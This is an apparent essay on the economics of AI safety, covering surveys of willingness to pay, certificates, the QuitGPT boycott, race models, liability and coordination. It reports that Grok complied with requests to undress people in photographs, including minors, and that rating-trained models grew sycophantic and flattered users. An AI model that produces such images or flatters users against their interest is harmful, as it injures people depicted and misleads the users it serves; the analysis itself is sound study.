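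Users valued privacy more when their tasks were more sensitive. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while their dislike of sponsored answers hardly changed.

Human review is hard to classify because a patient may not want a stranger to read a medical question, but reading suspicious conversations is one way to catch someone planning an attack. Taken literally, Zou's figure means that a developer that introduced human review would have to cut the price of a $20 subscription by more than half to keep it equally attractive. This probably overstates the price cut needed, since a developer could limit review to a few suspicious conversations and explain why. But the figure is consistent with customers' dislike of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and suggests that some safeguards have a negative elasticity.

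Accuracy is closer to the failure rate that *z* measures. In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose one of two health chatbots or neither. The women preferred chatbots with 100 per cent accurate answers, free access and privacy. Since nobody sells a chatbot that is always right, a developer can't tell from this how many customers it would gain by cutting serious mistakes from one in 500 answers to one in 1,000.

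Safety may also affect whether people buy AI at all. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly associated with how much they would pay. If trust causes the difference, a developer that gains more trust would mainly attract new customers, which is the market response. But enthusiasm for AI could explain both the trust and the willingness to pay.

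People's reasons for not using AI also depend on the task. Zou asked people who don't use AI for a particular task why they don't. For companionship, the main reason was distrust, and for personal advice it was worry about data. For coding, work and information, it was cost. Safety improvements may therefore attract few new customers for the tasks that companies pay most for.

### Why the answers overstate purchases

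People who agree to a higher price in a survey don't have to pay it, and they may want to sound responsible. An experiment also shows the privacy terms next to the price, where participants can't miss them. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Part of the gap comes from ignorance. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. People who knew used 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than otherwise similar people who didn't. That was twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that lack of information limits protective behaviour more than preferences do, although people who want to protect themselves may also be more likely to look up the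 policy.

Respondents who aren't spending their own money may also give too little weight to price, which would inflate the estimated dollar value of every other feature. In Zou's experiment, raising a plan's price by $1 reduced its share of choices by about one percentage point. If two $20 plans start with half the customers each, a plan that raises its price by 5 per cent then loses 2 per cent of its customers, which is a price elasticity of about 0.4. The answers in *Beyond Benchmarks* implied an elasticity of 1.4. If that figure is more accurate and the response to human review stays the same, avoiding review is worth about $3.20 a month instead of $11.20.

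Experiments with real money remove some of these problems. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people shopped on a simulated website. An AI could personalise their shopping and raise their earnings, but only if they shared data that might leak to a pricing algorithm. After a leak, the algorithm offered them less than half of the 100 coins they later bargained over. Fifty coins were worth $1, so a leak could cost them at most a dollar.

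Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent. About half of them used the AI, and the share was no different in a comparison group that risked losing the same amount in an ordinary lottery. Others knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, and they were less likely to use the AI when the risk came from a leak than when it came from a lottery. Buyers of real AI models usually don't know the failure rate either, so a developer that published a believable figure might gain customers even if the figure wasn't especially good.

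Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and participants bought the label at that price only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the label was worth to them. On average, they bid slightly more than the label could be expected to save them. People will evidently pay for safety when they understand the loss and can rely completely on the label. Neither is usually true outside the laboratory, and Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy.

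### Certificates without prices

Existing certificates are much less clear than that label. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested a certificate for "trustworthy AI" in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 participants. On a seven-point scale, the certificate raised intention to use an AI system by 1.1 points in the first experiment and more than 2 in the second, both with samples from social media. In the third, with a sample chosen to resemble the British population, it added only about half a point.

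People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less, so a certificate may help a seller partly by reducing trust in its uncertified rivals. More surprisingly, the certificate mattered no more for software that judges job applications than for software that recommends music. Higher stakes should make people care more about safety, but the participants only imagined that they had applied for a job. Real applicants also can't choose the software, because the employer buys it.

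The experiments included no prices or purchases, so they can't be used to estimate an elasticity. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that other researchers have found that labels make no difference even to trust.

### Leaving ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract

The largest public test of consumer behaviour came in early 2026. On February 27, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day, and some people called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

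Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on the Saturday from the day before. The table gives other day-to-day changes in the United States.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday | +51% | −13% |
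| Daily users, Saturday | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday | +8% | −5% |

Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level, so the weekend fall may have been largely routine. Visits to its website fell more, by 17 per cent from the previous week. Uninstalls can quadruple with little effect on total use if few people normally uninstall an app.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 12 per cent. A developer in Claude's position has much more to gain from such an episode, relative to its sales, than one in ChatGPT's position has to lose.

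More than 1.5 million people took part in the QuitGPT boycott, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). That is about 0.15 per cent of the billion monthly users ChatGPT reached in May, and taking part didn't necessarily mean cancelling a paid plan. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* describes the boycott as "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". It adds that ChatGPT's share of the American app market had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year before the dispute reached a crisis.

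Claude's gains lasted. Card payments by about 28 million American consumers suggest that the number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75 per cent between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). However, EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise to late January through February, so most of that rise came before Anthropic lost the contract. News of the dispute was already circulating, but Anthropic had also launched new products and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*, run a Super Bowl advertisement in the same period.

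These customers also probably weren't responding to safety in the sense of *z*, since ChatGPT didn't become more likely to give them wrong answers that weekend. Some objected to what the Pentagon might do with OpenAI's models, which is a concern about harm to other people. Others may have been taking sides politically, since President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

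Publicity probably also played a part. Downloads of both Claude and ChatGPT rose on the Friday, before OpenAI announced its agreement. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a way around their safeguards. According to The Next Web, this clash also helped Claude with consumers, but the card data ended too early to test that. If Claude gains customers both when its developer looks too strict for the Pentagon and when its safeguards may have failed, publicity explains the gains better than safety does.

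The episode therefore provides no estimate of *e_z*. A developer could reasonably conclude from it that a well-publicised refusal can win subscribers, at least for a small seller with a much larger rival. But the developer could not use it to predict the gain from halving its failure rate, a change that would attract far less attention.

### Grok's growth during a scandal

From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including minors, and it complied on a huge scale. Despite the bad publicity, Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026) found that downloads surged just as the news broke. Molla, in *Grok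 has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*, describes the app's rise while critics demanded its removal.

In January the company restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Grok downloads fell from more than 20 million that month to about 8.3 million in April, Social Media Today reports. Grok also lost existing users. Its mobile app had 13.9 million daily users in March and 12.2 million in April, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

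Users may have come for the harmful feature and left when they lost it, which would mean that demand had a negative elasticity with respect to the safeguard. But the restriction also removed harmless image-making from the free version, so some users may have left because they would now have to pay for it. The safeguard wasn't very effective either, since Reuters found in February that the chatbot would still produce sexualised images on request.

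Grok's growth had other causes too. Its market share was only 1.9 per cent in January 2025, so it was rising fast long before the scandal. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, thought the main cause was promotion on X. Some people may have avoided Grok in disgust, but too few to offset its growth in January. The people in the photographs suffered most of the harm, and they weren't necessarily Grok users. A developer that cared only about downloads would have found little reason in January's figures to act.

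### Government and company buyers

The Pentagon treated safeguards as a defect. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that a guardrail or a refusal could interrupt a military operation and that "we left our people at risk". To the Pentagon, a model that refuses an order has failed, and each failure could cause a very large loss. A safeguard that protects other people may therefore make a model less safe for this buyer.

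In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The decision could force other government contractors to stop using Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune that companies were pausing work with Anthropic because of the designation. If so, they were responding to the government's opinion of Anthropic, not to the number of mistakes Claude made. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

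Governments have also excluded models they considered too risky. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025 over concerns about data security. Such bans are evidence that some buyers apply pass-or-fail rules, but they can't be used to estimate an elasticity of demand, because nobody knows how much those governments would otherwise have bought.

Companies may apply similar rules before they compare prices. A bank that rejects a model at a security review never appears in that model's sales figures, so a researcher who studies only purchases would underestimate how much safety matters. No public data set seems to record which models companies rejected, why, and what they would have paid for a safer one.

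Market shares can give a rough idea of what users value most. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 per cent put Claude higher. Yet 58 per cent of users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and only 7 per cent had Claude. For coding, Claude was the first choice of 33 per cent of users. If trust explained its larger share in coding, Claude should also have done well in personal advice and other sensitive tasks, so coding ability is a simpler explanation.

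Using a product may also lead people to trust it. In Zou's survey, 76 per cent of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with only 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. The survey doesn't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to sign up. If use builds trust, a developer could increase sales more by offering a free trial than by obtaining a safety certificate.

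### When users prefer flattery

Some customers prefer a model that is worse for them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments showing that people tend to prefer sycophantic models, which agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong, to models that push back. Sycophantic models can also make people less willing to repair their relationships after a quarrel, which harms the friend or partner too.

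A developer that trains its models on user ratings can end up selling flattery without intending to. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had extra training on ratings that these people and others had given two years earlier. Participants preferred those two to a generic model and to one given only a description of the user. But the extra training had also made the models more sycophantic, more likely to seek a relationship with the user and more long-winded. The experiment can't show how much of the preference was for flattery, since the training changed all of these together. A developer that maximises ratings would keep all of these changes anyway. It would probably also train its models to refuse less, because a user who wanted an answer is unlikely to rate a refusal highly.

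In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users protested, some because they felt attached to the old model, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Users were protesting the sudden loss of a familiar writing style and a model they had built their routines around, as well as the loss of flattery. But a developer that watches its subscriptions would notice angry customers within hours, while a user whose judgement slowly gets worse may never complain. The developer would learn to make changes like this one gradually, or to avoid them.

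Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether telling people about AI sycophancy changes what they want. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label above the chat, and others saw one of three banners, chosen at random. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

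The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings reduced people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a warning was about as keen to return as someone at the 44th to 46th percentile of those who saw no label. None of the banners reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

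This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to randomly assigning a safety label to an AI product. Every participant used the same model, so the experiment measures the response to perceived safety. The response was small, but participants had no frank alternative to choose and weren't paying. The result suggests that a developer would lose few users by giving an honest warning. It also suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for fixing the model, since people who trusted the chatbot less still seemed to be influenced by it.

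### An experiment that would give an estimate

The simplest useful experiment would take place on a website that sells access to many models. A random half of buyers would see an audited failure rate next to each price, and the other half would see only the price. The difference in sales of the safer models between the two groups would measure the effect of the information. Yelp ran much the same experiment with restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco.

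To estimate *e_z* itself, the developer would have to vary actual safety as well. It could offer new customers one of two versions of a model at the same price, one of which completes twice as many tasks per serious failure. Half the customers offered each version would see its failure rate. Suppose the safer version sells 5 per cent more when buyers see the rate and 1 per cent more when they don't. Since safety has doubled, the elasticity over that range is 0.05 with the information and 0.01 without it. The second figure is the elasticity in the market as it is now, and the first is what it could be with a trusted audit.

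Random discounts in the same experiment would show the same buyers' price elasticity. If this elasticity were 1.5, the ratio *e_z*/*e_p* would be about 3.3 per cent with the information and 0.7 per cent without it. Under the Dorfman–Steiner condition, these are the shares of revenue that a profit-seeking developer would spend on safety.

If 10 per cent of visitors normally buy, the experiment would need about 58,000 visitors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent increase in sales. Detecting a 1 per cent increase would take more than a million in each group. The experiment would also have to run for months, because customers who learn about safety from experience won't react immediately. It would provide little evidence about hospitals, which buy through negotiated contracts and are too few for this kind of test.

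Deliberately selling some customers a less safe model would be hard to justify. A developer could instead release a safety improvement gradually and choose at random which customers get it first, though it shouldn't delay an urgent repair.

Researchers at Rice University and the University of Notre Dame have registered a choice experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, due to finish at the end of 2027. It will vary the provider, the assistant's capabilities and the price, but its public summary doesn't mention safety. It will also record stated preferences rather than actual purchases. AI developers are better placed to observe purchases, because they already test new versions on random groups of users and know which of those users pay.

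## Harms that fall on people who are not customers

The argument that customers will make AI safe has four premises: buyers bear the harm when a model fails, they can see the risk, they can buy elsewhere, and developers have time to respond. Askell and colleagues describe a version from the economics of product safety, in which informed buyers refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years protects its reputation.

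Many AI buyers can't see the risk, and some can't easily leave. Better audits and easier switching would help with these problems. But the first and last premises can fail even when every buyer is well informed and free to leave.

### Paying for a twentieth of the harm

External harm is harm that falls on neither the seller nor the buyer. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles with a brake fault that could lengthen their stopping distance. Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI models that make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

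Suppose a model is expected to cause $1 billion of harm a year, and buyers bear 5 per cent of it, or $50 million. The developer is considering four precautions (all the numbers are invented).

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Total harm prevented | Buyers' part of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against known faults | $10 million | $300 million | $15 million |
| Screening requests | $20 million | $200 million | $10 million |
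| Reviewing suspicious accounts | $40 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| Reviewing every conversation | $60 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The first three precautions prevent more harm than they cost. But buyers will pay only for the training, even if they know all these figures. They bear only 5 per cent of the harm, so a precaution must prevent at least $20 of harm for every dollar it costs to be worth paying for. Screening and account reviews would together prevent $300 million of harm for $60 million, but customers have no reason to pay for them.

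The shortfall is less extreme when a developer can raise safety gradually. In the earlier example of a buyer who loses $50,000 per failure, the seller made its model fail only once in 100,000 tasks. If a failure does $50,000 of harm but the buyer bears only $2,500 of it, the seller reduces failures only to about one in 22,000 tasks. It spends 11 cents a task on prevention and leaves $2.24 a task in expected harm. Spending another 39 cents a task would prevent $1.74 of that harm. Although the buyer bears only a twentieth of the harm, the model fails about 4.5 times as often as it should, rather than 20 times, because the first improvements prevent the most failures.

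The share of harm that buyers bear varies widely. A student bears nearly all the harm from a wrong date in an essay. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers gains from the harm and so would pay to have less protection.

### When customers want leniency

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private businesses, most of which also repair cars. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the businesses can't compete on price. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice.

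*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose car failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. That is a serious loss for a garage, since servicing and repairing one car can bring in more than $2,000 a year.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

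Garages with many competitors nearby had higher pass rates even after Bennett and colleagues allowed for the possibility that they see better-kept cars, by adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. The effect did not appear at facilities that test only their own organisation's fleet and have no customers to lose. It was also absent for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate, and for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which still had to find customers, responded to competition most strongly. Bennett and colleagues didn't observe fraud directly, but illegal leniency explains this pattern better than the other explanations they considered.

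Fixed prices also made hospitals compete on quality, and patients often benefited. Garages competed on quality too, but drivers wanted a garage that would pass their cars. If *z* measures how strictly a garage tests, its *e_z* is negative, and nearby rivals make it more negative. The problem persisted even though the state inspected testing facilities nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

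Some AI customers are in the same position as the drivers. A person who wants help with a fraud will look for the model that refuses least, and some of Grok's users seem to have chosen it because it would undress people in photographs. Most customers don't want this, but they dislike wrongful refusals, and a developer that loosens its filters to please them may also let through more harmful requests. Still, the pressure to be lenient is probably weaker than in emissions testing. Drivers buy a test only because the law requires it, while AI customers buy a useful product, and safeguards are one of its many features.

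### Giving up a skill that buyers may want

Developers sometimes make a product worse for some buyers to protect other people. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Security firms that use AI to find holes in their clients' defences would probably have preferred the higher-scoring version.

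The previous model scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and attackers still got a much better tool than before. The model's general appeal doesn't seem to have suffered much either. By early December it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Removing the material makes particular sense for a model that anyone can download, because Moonshot can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. But Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, so we can't tell from this case how much a developer would give up purely to protect people who aren't its customers.

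### The race to be first

Customers usually discipline a seller after something has gone wrong. They leave, sales fall, and the seller repairs the product. This takes time and may not work at all if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Economic models of the race to build much more powerful AI mostly leave out customer discipline. In these models, the first developer to succeed wins a large prize.

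*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed.

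A much simpler invented race makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a developer's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The winner's model causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of its budget that went on speed, and the winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster. With *n* equal developers, each does best by spending this share of its budget on speed:

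(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

That is 33 per cent with two developers, 40 per cent with three and 44 per cent with five. A developer that accounts for a fifth of the industry's speed can improve its odds more by speeding up than one that already accounts for half, because it has more to take from its rivals. The formula does not contain *e_z*, so the result is the same however much customers care about safety.

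Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose safe AGI would be worth $10 billion to the winner, but building it carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys every firm's existing $50 billion business. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because its expected loss of $15 billion would exceed its expected gain of $7 billion. If rivals will build it anyway, a firm that stays out still has an expected loss of $15 billion. Joining with a one-in-five chance of winning reduces that loss to $13.6 billion, provided that the firm's entry doesn't add to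 the risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs to isolate their incentive to hurry. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. In an illustrative case with three developers, a rule that slows all of them is worthwhile to them if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A developer deciding alone requires about 8.3 points. Slowing down alone removes only a third of the hazard that a common delay would remove, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points reflect the developer's worse chance of winning the prize.

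In this scenario, racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximises their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. At the same strength, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers and 81 per cent with four.

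These results hold only if being first brings a large reward. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. The advantage of having the best model also seems brief, judging by how quickly leading models lose revenue share on OpenRouter. A brief lead is worth less, but it can also keep developers racing indefinitely to stay ahead.

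### Releasing before testing

Choi and colleagues study a less dramatic race, in which two developers decide whether to release a model now or test it first. Suppose a safe model earns $1 billion in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its developer $1 billion in liability before it is withdrawn. A model has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a test lasting one period would reveal any flaw. A developer without a competitor would earn $100 million less on average by releasing the model immediately than by testing it first. The two developers would earn the most in total if both waited for the test.

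But a developer that releases early and turns out to have a safe model keeps 80 per cent of the market when its rival arrives, instead of half. If the two models' flaws are unrelated, both models are safe about 20 per cent of the time, so this advantage is worth $61 million. That isn't enough to justify releasing early if the rival waits. But if the rival releases early, the two share the market and the expected loss, so releasing early too costs only $50 million. Both developers may therefore wait, or both may release early because each fears losing market share to the other.

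The models may instead share most of their flaws. With a correlation of 0.8, both are safe 40 per cent of the time, and the advantage of being first rises to $120 million. Each developer then releases early regardless of what the other does.

When tests reveal little, shared flaws can instead lead each developer to wait for the other to take the risk, even when both would gain from an early release. The delay protects outsiders whom the product would have harmed, but customers go without a product that might have been safe. In the cases that Choi and colleagues work out, developers release early too often when the chance of a flaw is a little over one half. At somewhat higher risks they can release early too rarely, and at very high risks neither releases early.

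### How spending produces safety

Another race model contains an elasticity that is easy to confuse with *e_z*. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends 1 per cent more on both, its safety changes by this percentage:

α − θβ

Here α is how strongly safety responds to spending on safety, β is how strongly performance responds to spending on performance, and θ is how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If all three are one half, the extra spending raises safety by 0.25 per cent. If θ is 1.5 and the other two stay the same, safety falls by 0.25 per cent, because performance grows faster than the developer's ability to control it.

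This elasticity describes how spending affects safety, while *e_z* describes how safety affects sales. If the first were 0.25 and the second zero, a developer could make its model safer quite easily but would gain no customers by doing so.

The two elasticities also matter for different policies. An audit that lets buyers see safety can raise *e_z* but doesn't change α − θβ. In Jensen and colleagues' model, which has no customers, a higher price for computing power makes identical developers safer only when α − θβ is negative, because they then cut back on performance that was rising faster than safety. They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can afford to spend heavily on safety, and it does so because it would bear part of the cost of a disaster.

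### Buyers who care about strangers

One reply to the argument about external harm is that buyers aren't entirely selfish. Suppose a buyer who bears $2,500 of each $50,000 failure counts a stranger's loss at a tenth of its value. The buyer then acts as if a failure cost $7,250, and the seller improves its model from one failure in 22,000 tasks to one in 38,000, which is still short of the best rate of one in 100,000.

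Buyers who care about harm to other people must also be willing to leave. The QuitGPT boycott, which was partly about such harm, was tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base. This suggests that either concern or willingness to act on it was limited, although some customers may have left without joining the boycott.

Customers' demand for safety is least effective against deliberate misuse. If a thousand hospitals insist on a model that won't help with cyberattacks, an attacker can still buy from a developer that doesn't serve hospitals. Competition lets all customers choose the level of safety they want, including careless and malicious ones. A monopolist that sold everyone the same version would apply the hospitals' safety preferences to the attacker too, if the hospitals were its marginal buyers.

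### A disaster that hurts every seller

A second reply is that a disaster would ruin the industry, so developers have a selfish reason to prevent it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, test this idea with two firms that choose how fast to improve their models while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if at least one firm gets ahead of the safety research.

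The firms race when the hazard is low, but when it is high, each holds back out of self-interest, even without regulation. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, because the firms give up less by keeping pace with that research.

However, the firms count only their own profits, so even enormous harm to everyone else would not affect whether they race. Suppose those profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. If the firms start tied at the limit of what is safe, both do better by racing as long as the hazard of disaster stays below 5 per cent a year. At 4 per cent a year, both still do better by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about one third.

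The reply is therefore strongest for disasters that are likely and would destroy the industry. It is much weaker for a series of frauds or fake images, each of which can ruin a victim without noticeably reducing any developer's sales. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported slowing the development of the most advanced models. They may be worried about the public, but they could also want a rule purely out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' worry that government intervention might mainly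 protect established firms' profits.

### Making developers pay

If liability rules required developers to compensate everyone their models harmed, developers would have a reason to take all three worthwhile precautions in the first example, even though customers would pay for only one. Without liability or regulation, a developer may want to provide a safeguard but find it unprofitable. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for rules requiring companies to invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition.

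Choi and colleagues work out how large the liability should be for a monopolist. Measure everything in units of the profit from a safe model, and let *C* be what customers gain from it beyond the price they pay. Let *D* be the total harm an unsafe model would do. The monopolist's interest matches society's when

liability = *D*/(1 + *C*)

Suppose the profit is $1 billion, customers gain $3 billion, and an unsafe model would do $20 billion of harm. The right liability is then $5 billion, because the monopolist would release the model only if the chance of a flaw were below one in six, which is also when release is best for society. With a liability of only $1 billion, the monopolist would release a model that was almost as likely to be unsafe as safe. If it had to pay the full $20 billion, it would withhold the model whenever the chance of a flaw exceeded about 5 per cent, because it would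 bear all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. However, a $5 billion liability would not cover most of the harm, so victims would need compensation from another source.

Courts may struggle to hold a developer liable. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims often can't trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers keep much of their risk management private. The developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user may also share responsibility. When AI agents act with little supervision, it is even harder to decide who was at fault. If victims win compensation in only a quarter of the cases in which the developer is responsible, its expected liability is a quarter of what the law intends, unless courts award more in the cases that succeed.

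Liability also can't exceed what a firm can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But a developer with assets of $20 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $100 million, and a profit-seeking developer won't take it. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers were able to cover such a loss and tell which models are safer. At present, many are excluding AI losses from their policies.

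*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe releases, even when the worst outcome is human extinction, because smaller accidents and extinction can stem from the same failure to align a model with human intentions. If they do, a developer that prevents smaller accidents to avoid paying damages also reduces the risk of extinction, for which it could never pay.

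For this to work fully, damages for the smaller accidents would have to be very high. Suppose an uncorrected flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 1 per cent chance of causing the $100 billion disaster instead. The expected harm is $1.05 billion, but the developer with $20 billion expects to pay only $250 million. A court could make up the $800 million difference by charging $17 billion for the $1 billion accident. The developer could barely afford this, and a court might well refuse to impose it. If the disaster came from a different flaw that caused no smaller accidents, higher damages for those accidents would do nothing to prevent it.

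Liability can also prevent a premature release. In the example with two developers and a correlation of 0.8, raising each developer's liability from $1 billion to about $1.3 billion would make both wait for the test. Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between models, but doubt that governments can do much about either. They therefore see a case for regulating releases directly, based on their risk.

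### Slowing down together

Askell and colleagues think many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If so, responsible development is a collective-action problem in which each company would take more care if it could rely on its rivals to do the same. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, have a lot to gain from cooperating, and would all suffer badly if nobody cooperated. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by being careless while its rivals are careful. Developers could improve these conditions by sharing safety research and opening more of their work to oversight.

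The race models differ on what one developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a developer credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each developer would have without it, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small. In the case calculated for a large slowdown, rivals match only part of it, so the industry achieves much less than it would under a common rule.

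On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI or set penalties. Gan expects it to reduce the danger without slowing the race, since each developer still gains as much from hurrying. Bengio and colleagues, writing before the accord, found little evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long run. In Gan's scenario, raising every developer's safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because developers also shift computing power from customers to faster research.
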